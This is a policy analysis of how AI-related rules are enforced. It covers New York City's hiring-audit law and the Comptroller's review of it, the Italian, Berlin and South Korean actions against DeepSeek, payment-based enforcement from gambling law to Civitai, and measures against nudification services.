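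Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. These good results probably reflect which audits employers chose to publish. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer in New York withdrew a report that contained ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

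An employer has a reason to hide a bad audit result, because an applicant's lawyer could use it in a discrimination case. The law requires employers to publish their results but gives them no protection when they do. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on statistical disparities. This lowers the risk of federal enforcement, but applicants can still sue.

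### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a review published on 2 December 2025. The review covered the law's first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

Part of the explanation was the city's 311 helpline. The Comptroller's staff called it posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

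The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available to it.

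The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply. Neither review examined employers that had published nothing, and the most serious violations would be among those employers. The figure of 17 counts potential violations, not companies, so it doesn't mean that about half of the 32 broke the law.

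The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since the department had hardly looked for evidence and its complaint system lost most of the test calls. The second is more reasonable, because an inspector who spends a month on unpaid wages can recover money for workers, while a month spent on missing audits produces fines and an audit report.

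The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review some of them.

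### A more aggressive department

The department changed direction under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among the department's early concerns.

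Hiring audits do not seem to have been the department's first priority. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reviews the department's actions up to April and describes none under Local Law 144. It does describe a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency for charging job-seekers illegal fees. Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, so the department was already investigating a type of business bound by the law, but over fees rather than audits.

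In October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department's main new AI proposal that month would make companies disclose their customer service chatbots and let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

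The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't change private employers' duties. A City Council bill from May 2026 would create an office to receive complaints about unlawful uses of AI, run an online portal and recommend enforcement. The portal would help people who know that something went wrong, but most rejected applicants don't know whether anything did.

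### Enforcing a rule on software that applicants cannot see

A rejected applicant cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision, or how much the program's score counted. Without notice from the employer, the applicant doesn't know there is anything to complain about, so an employer can avoid complaints by breaking its duty to give notice. Wright and colleagues believed that the department could not investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the law allows it to.

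The fines give employers little reason to comply. The maximum is $500 for a first violation, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate that fines could reach $547,500 a year. If the chance of being caught were 1%, the expected cost would be about $5,500. The audit could easily cost more than that, and the employer would then have to publish a result that might help someone sue.

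The text of *Local Law 144 of 2021* also makes each failure to notify a candidate a separate violation. If the department counted every applicant, an employer that screened 10,000 people without notice would owe $5 million at $500 per violation. That would worry a large employer, but Wright and colleagues consider it unclear how violations should be counted.

Employers also have some fair objections. The definition is hard to apply, and a published ratio can make a fair tool look biased. If a tool gives 50 men and 50 women the same 30% chance of selection, luck will produce a ratio below 0.8 more than 40% of the time. With 2,000 of each, that would almost never happen. Pooling data with other employers reduces the problem, as would publishing a margin of error beside each ratio. Congress or a state could also limit how opponents may use an audit in court. That would remove the main reason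 to hide one, but people rejected by a biased tool would lose useful evidence.

If the definition were broadened to cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, employers could no longer exempt themselves by adjusting a percentage. The change would also burden employers whose software barely affects hiring decisions, though an annual calculation on pooled data should not cost each of them much.

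The city also has no register of who uses hiring software, whereas providers of high-risk hiring systems in the EU will have to register those systems in a database from December 2027. New York could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to assess applicants and, if it claims an exemption, why. A false declaration would be a violation, and the department could prove it from the employer's own files without waiting for a complaint.

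The department could check the declarations against vendors' customer lists, if vendors provided them or it could subpoena them. That check would miss employers that had built their own tools on downloaded models. To find them, inspectors would have to visit a sample of the companies that had declared no use.

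## Offshore AI services with no local company

A government cannot send an inspector to a company whose offices, staff and bank accounts are all abroad, the way New York can send one to an employer that ignores its hiring law. It can order the company to comply and, if that fails, turn to the businesses that connect the service to local users. In 2025 Italy, Berlin and South Korea each tried at least one of these approaches with DeepSeek's chatbot.

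### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. A day later the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

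When the Garante issued the order, the website still worked and existing users could still log in. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so DeepSeek could comply only by blocking Italian users. Violating the order carries fines and a criminal penalty, but DeepSeek had nothing in Italy that the authorities could seize.

The Garante also could not make internet providers block the site. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reports that the Garante wrote to an association of smaller providers, which took no action because it had no obligation to. Italian law let authorities order blocks against illegal betting and pirated football, but not against breaches of privacy.

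A second Italian authority made more progress with DeepSeek by making smaller demands. In April 2025 the competition and consumer regulator opened a case about DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered permanent warnings in Italian, translated terms of use, and work on reducing errors. The regulator accepted the offer in its decision of 16 December (AGCM, 2025). PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that it closed the case without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that the regulator could reopen the case and fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if the company broke its promises.

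The decision shows that the Garante's order had changed little. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, officials asked the chatbot how it was, and it answered. DeepSeek also promised to show the Italian terms to visitors with Italian internet addresses, and if it can recognise those visitors, it can also block them.

### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to remove its app from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp decided against a fine because she could not enforce one in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*.

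Instead, she used the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to an online platform and requires the platform to review the report. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced on 27 June that she had reported the app to Apple and Google. Both refused to block it. Her *Jahresbericht 2025* says she would next complain to the two companies and could then start an out-of-court dispute procedure.

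Apple and Google had some reason to hesitate. Kamp relied on the EU's restrictions on transferring personal data abroad. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, point to official EU guidance that these restrictions do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users, though other parts of the law do. The two companies would have had to decide a question that specialists dispute. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* also warns that an app could become illegal in one member state and remain lawful in another because of non-binding notices. A court order addressed to the stores would spare them from deciding the disputed question and make a finding of illegality in one state easier to appeal.

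### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, without their consent. It recommended a pause, and DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it.

The app returned on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had appointed a local representative, published a Korean privacy policy, introduced age checks and let users keep their prompts out of training. It had also stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. However, the commission had not yet verified that Volcano Engine had deleted the prompts it already held, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Christakis and Raj report that the commission planned inspections at least twice a year.

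They suggest that DeepSeek cooperated because South Korea mattered more to it commercially than any single European country, and because the commission had previously made another company destroy an AI model. Both explanations are plausible, but South Korea also gave DeepSeek a list of changes it could make to return to the market. Greece got a similar result with a narrow demand. On 21 May 2025 its regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, and the company did so a week later. European authorities now have a contact address, though the representative is a Viennese firm that DeepSeek hired.

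As of January 2026, Italy's ban remained formally in force, the DeepSeek app was still in the German app stores, and Koreans could download it normally. Christakis and Raj credit regulation with keeping DeepSeek's market share low in the West while its downloads worldwide rose by 960% in nine months. But the app never left the German stores, so distrust of the company or satisfaction with its American rivals may explain the low share as much as regulation does.

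None of the three authorities tried to restrict the weights of DeepSeek's models. A privacy regulator does not need to, because a copy running on a user's own machine sends no data to China. If the authorities had instead objected to what the model could help people do, removing the app would have achieved almost nothing.

### The businesses a state can bind

| Business | What it can withdraw | What remains possible |
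|---|---|---|
| App store | Downloads, updates and payments inside the app | Using the website or an app already installed |
| Card network or bank | Card payments | Paying in cryptocurrency, or disguising the seller |
| Advertising platform | Advertisements that bring in new users | Spreading links in chat groups and on forums |
| Search engine | Search results | Following a link or typing the address |
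| Host | The servers the service runs on | Moving to another host, perhaps abroad |
| Internet provider | The connection between its customers and the site | Using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where the user is |

A hosting company can do the most damage to an offshore service at once. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for fake pornographic videos of celebrities, closed after a service provider cut it off and it lost its data. But a host abroad may ignore the state just as the operator does.

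Blocking by internet providers is easy to get around, but many people don't bother. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied British court orders against piracy sites. When providers blocked only the Pirate Bay in 2012, its users did not turn to paid services. When providers blocked 19 sites the next year, users of those sites increased their use of paid streaming by about 12%. A state that blocks one chatbot but leaves twenty similar ones available should expect a result like that of the Pirate Bay block.

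A block can also serve as a bargaining tool, but only if the operator wants its users back. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Both lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

### Online gambling after the 2006 act

The United States had to deal with offshore websites long before chatbots. In the early 2000s, millions of Americans gambled on sites run from places such as Antigua and Costa Rica, where American prosecutors had little power. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 therefore focused on payments.

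The act makes it a crime for a gambling business to accept money for unlawful online bets, with up to five years in prison. It does not punish players. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for the payment industry, and banks had to comply from June 2010. Card payments are the easiest to police. Every business that accepts cards has a four-digit code for its type of trade, and 7995 stands for gambling. A customer's bank can refuse an online payment that carries this code. But the seller's own bank assigns the code, so a dishonest seller with a careless bank can get the code for another trade, such as a florist's.

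The act quickly drove out the companies with the most to lose. PartyGaming, which was listed in London and earned most of its revenue from Americans, stopped accepting their bets when the act became law. Its shares had already lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and took over much of the market.

In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of both companies, alleging that the companies had disguised players' deposits as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls, and had invested in a struggling Utah bank in return for its help with payments. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing. The payment rules had pushed many players to Full Tilt, which turned out to owe its players about $390 million while holding about $60 million. Its American customers waited until 2014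 for refunds.

Other offshore sites replaced them. In 2022 the American Gaming Association estimated that Americans bet about $64 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore sportsbooks, and another $338 billion at unlicensed online casinos. The association relied on a survey, and it represents licensed casinos, which benefit from a large estimate. But even if the true figures were a tenth as high, the act would not have closed the market.

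The rules also blocked lawful payments, because banks risk little by refusing too many. New Jersey legalised online casinos in 2013, but a year after they opened, the state's regulator reported that only about 73% of Visa deposits and 44% of Mastercard deposits went through. An AI law that made banks responsible for spotting illegal services would probably also block payments to lawful ones, particularly small companies whose business a bank finds hard to understand. Banks already refuse lawful payments when screening for sanctions.

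A ban on foreign AI outputs could face a trade complaint like the one Antigua brought against American gambling law. Antigua argued at the WTO that the United States barred foreign gambling sites while tolerating domestic online betting on horses. It won, and in 2007 gained the right to suspend $21 million a year in obligations to protect American intellectual property.

### Civitai and its payment company

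Card companies can also act without any law. Civitai, an American website, lets people share image-generating models, many of them small add-ons that enable an open-weight model to draw a particular style or person. In a 2025 study, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women.

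In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, including depictions of incest and self-harm, under pressure from payment companies. The bans did not satisfy them. On 20 May Civitai announced that its card processor would stop serving it three days later, because the processor would no longer support sites that allowed explicit AI-generated content. On 23 May it banned models and images of real people, explaining that specialist payment companies required this to continue talks. Members could still pay in cryptocurrency.

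Within weeks, the payment companies had pressed Civitai into removing models of real people, which no American regulator had attempted. No federal law required the removal. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed the same week, requires platforms to remove intimate images when the people shown object, but it does not cover the models that produce the images.

After the models were removed from Civitai, users organised to upload them again to Hugging Face, where the technology publication 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them in July 2025. That is about one-seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted. The rest may still exist on private drives, but any particular model is now harder to find.

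Civitai complained that payment companies treat AI sites with adult content as high-risk even when the content is legal and moderated. Two months later, the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games after an Australian campaign group lobbied payment companies. Mastercard said it had not required this, but Steam's owner said payment processors had cited Mastercard's rules. When neither side accepts responsibility, a developer cannot find out which rule its game broke or appeal the decision.

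This criticism is right about the process, though it is weaker for deepfakes of real women than for legal games about fictional people. The process would not be fixed if a government merely encouraged the card companies to act. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against Thomas Dart, an Illinois sheriff who had written to Visa and Mastercard to make them stop serving Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex. Both did so within days. The judges held that an official may not use threats to make a third party suppress what he could not suppress himself. A statute that defined the illegal service and let courts order banks to stop paying it would give the site a chance to defend itself.

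### Nudification services

"Nudification" services turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually of a woman and without her knowledge. Most run on open-weight image models, so new ones are cheap to set up. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 of these websites. Together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous six months and might earn up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. The operators may be offshore, but many of their suppliers are large American companies with offices in Europe.

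In November 2025 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech, which ran the site Undress.cc, £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for not answering Ofcom's questions. The larger fine did not depend on what the site did to the women in the photographs. Ofcom's fines are hard to collect abroad, and the American forum 4chan refused to pay one of £20,000 in October 2025. But Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, and internet providers to block it.

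In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By the following summer, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. Indicator found many other sites still operating in 2025, but it counted visitors rather than visits, so its figures cannot show whether use fell.

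Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, in June 2025 to stop it advertising its Crush AI apps on Facebook and Instagram. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher at Cornell Tech, had found more than 8,000 of these advertisements in the first two weeks of the year, and about 90% of the traffic to Crush AI's sites came from Meta's platforms. Joy Timeline had broken its contract with Meta, but Meta was also the main source of Crush AI's customers. Meta could have hurt Crush AI's business more by checking the advertisements before selling the space.

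App stores have a similar conflict, since they take a share of what apps earn. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit, reported 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photographs. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many were general photo or face-swapping apps, so those totals greatly overstate their use for nudification. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the report.

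The EU's ban on AI nudification apps, which carries the AI Act's highest fines, took effect on 2 December 2026. It can apply to foreign providers under the Act's rules on scope, but the European Commission does not seem to be relying on those providers to obey. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that officials there have begun asking Google, Apple and Meta how people come to find and download such apps. These companies have far more to lose in Europe than the apps' operators do. Unlike Berlin's commissioner, the Commission can itself fine the largest platforms when they neglect their duties under the Digital Services Act.

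### Which services depend on payments

Indicator's upper estimate is about 16 cents in revenue per monthly visitor. Website advertising commonly pays a few dollars per thousand views, so a visitor who opened five pages would bring in one or two cents. Payment pressure should therefore hurt nudification sites badly, because they could not easily replace lost card payments with advertising, and the large advertising networks refuse such sites anyway.

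Whether it closes them depends on their costs. Suppose a site spends a share c of its revenue on servers and staff, and a share s of its revenue survives when customers have to pay in cryptocurrency. The site still makes money if

s > c

A site that trained its own model might need half its revenue to cover costs, and few could keep half their customers after losing conventional payment methods. A site that runs a free open-weight model might need only 10%, and one customer in ten may well be willing to buy cryptocurrency. Open-weight models therefore make it harder to close a service by cutting off payments, even though the payments are no harder to trace.

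Restricting payments does not affect a service that charges nothing. AGCM found that DeepSeek offered its chatbot free in Italy and did not advertise it there beyond posts on its own social media accounts. DeepSeek also sells access to developers, and a payment rule could cover those sales. If a free service is funded by advertising, a state would have to act against the advertisers and the networks that place their advertisements instead of the banks.

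Software that people run at home has no operator to cut off. Hawkins and colleagues note that someone can make a deepfake model of a person from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. No one makes money from the model, and no bank or app store is involved. The state can still ask model repositories to stop offering such models and prosecute people who make or share the pictures. In February 2026, Britain made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, whichever program the offender uses.
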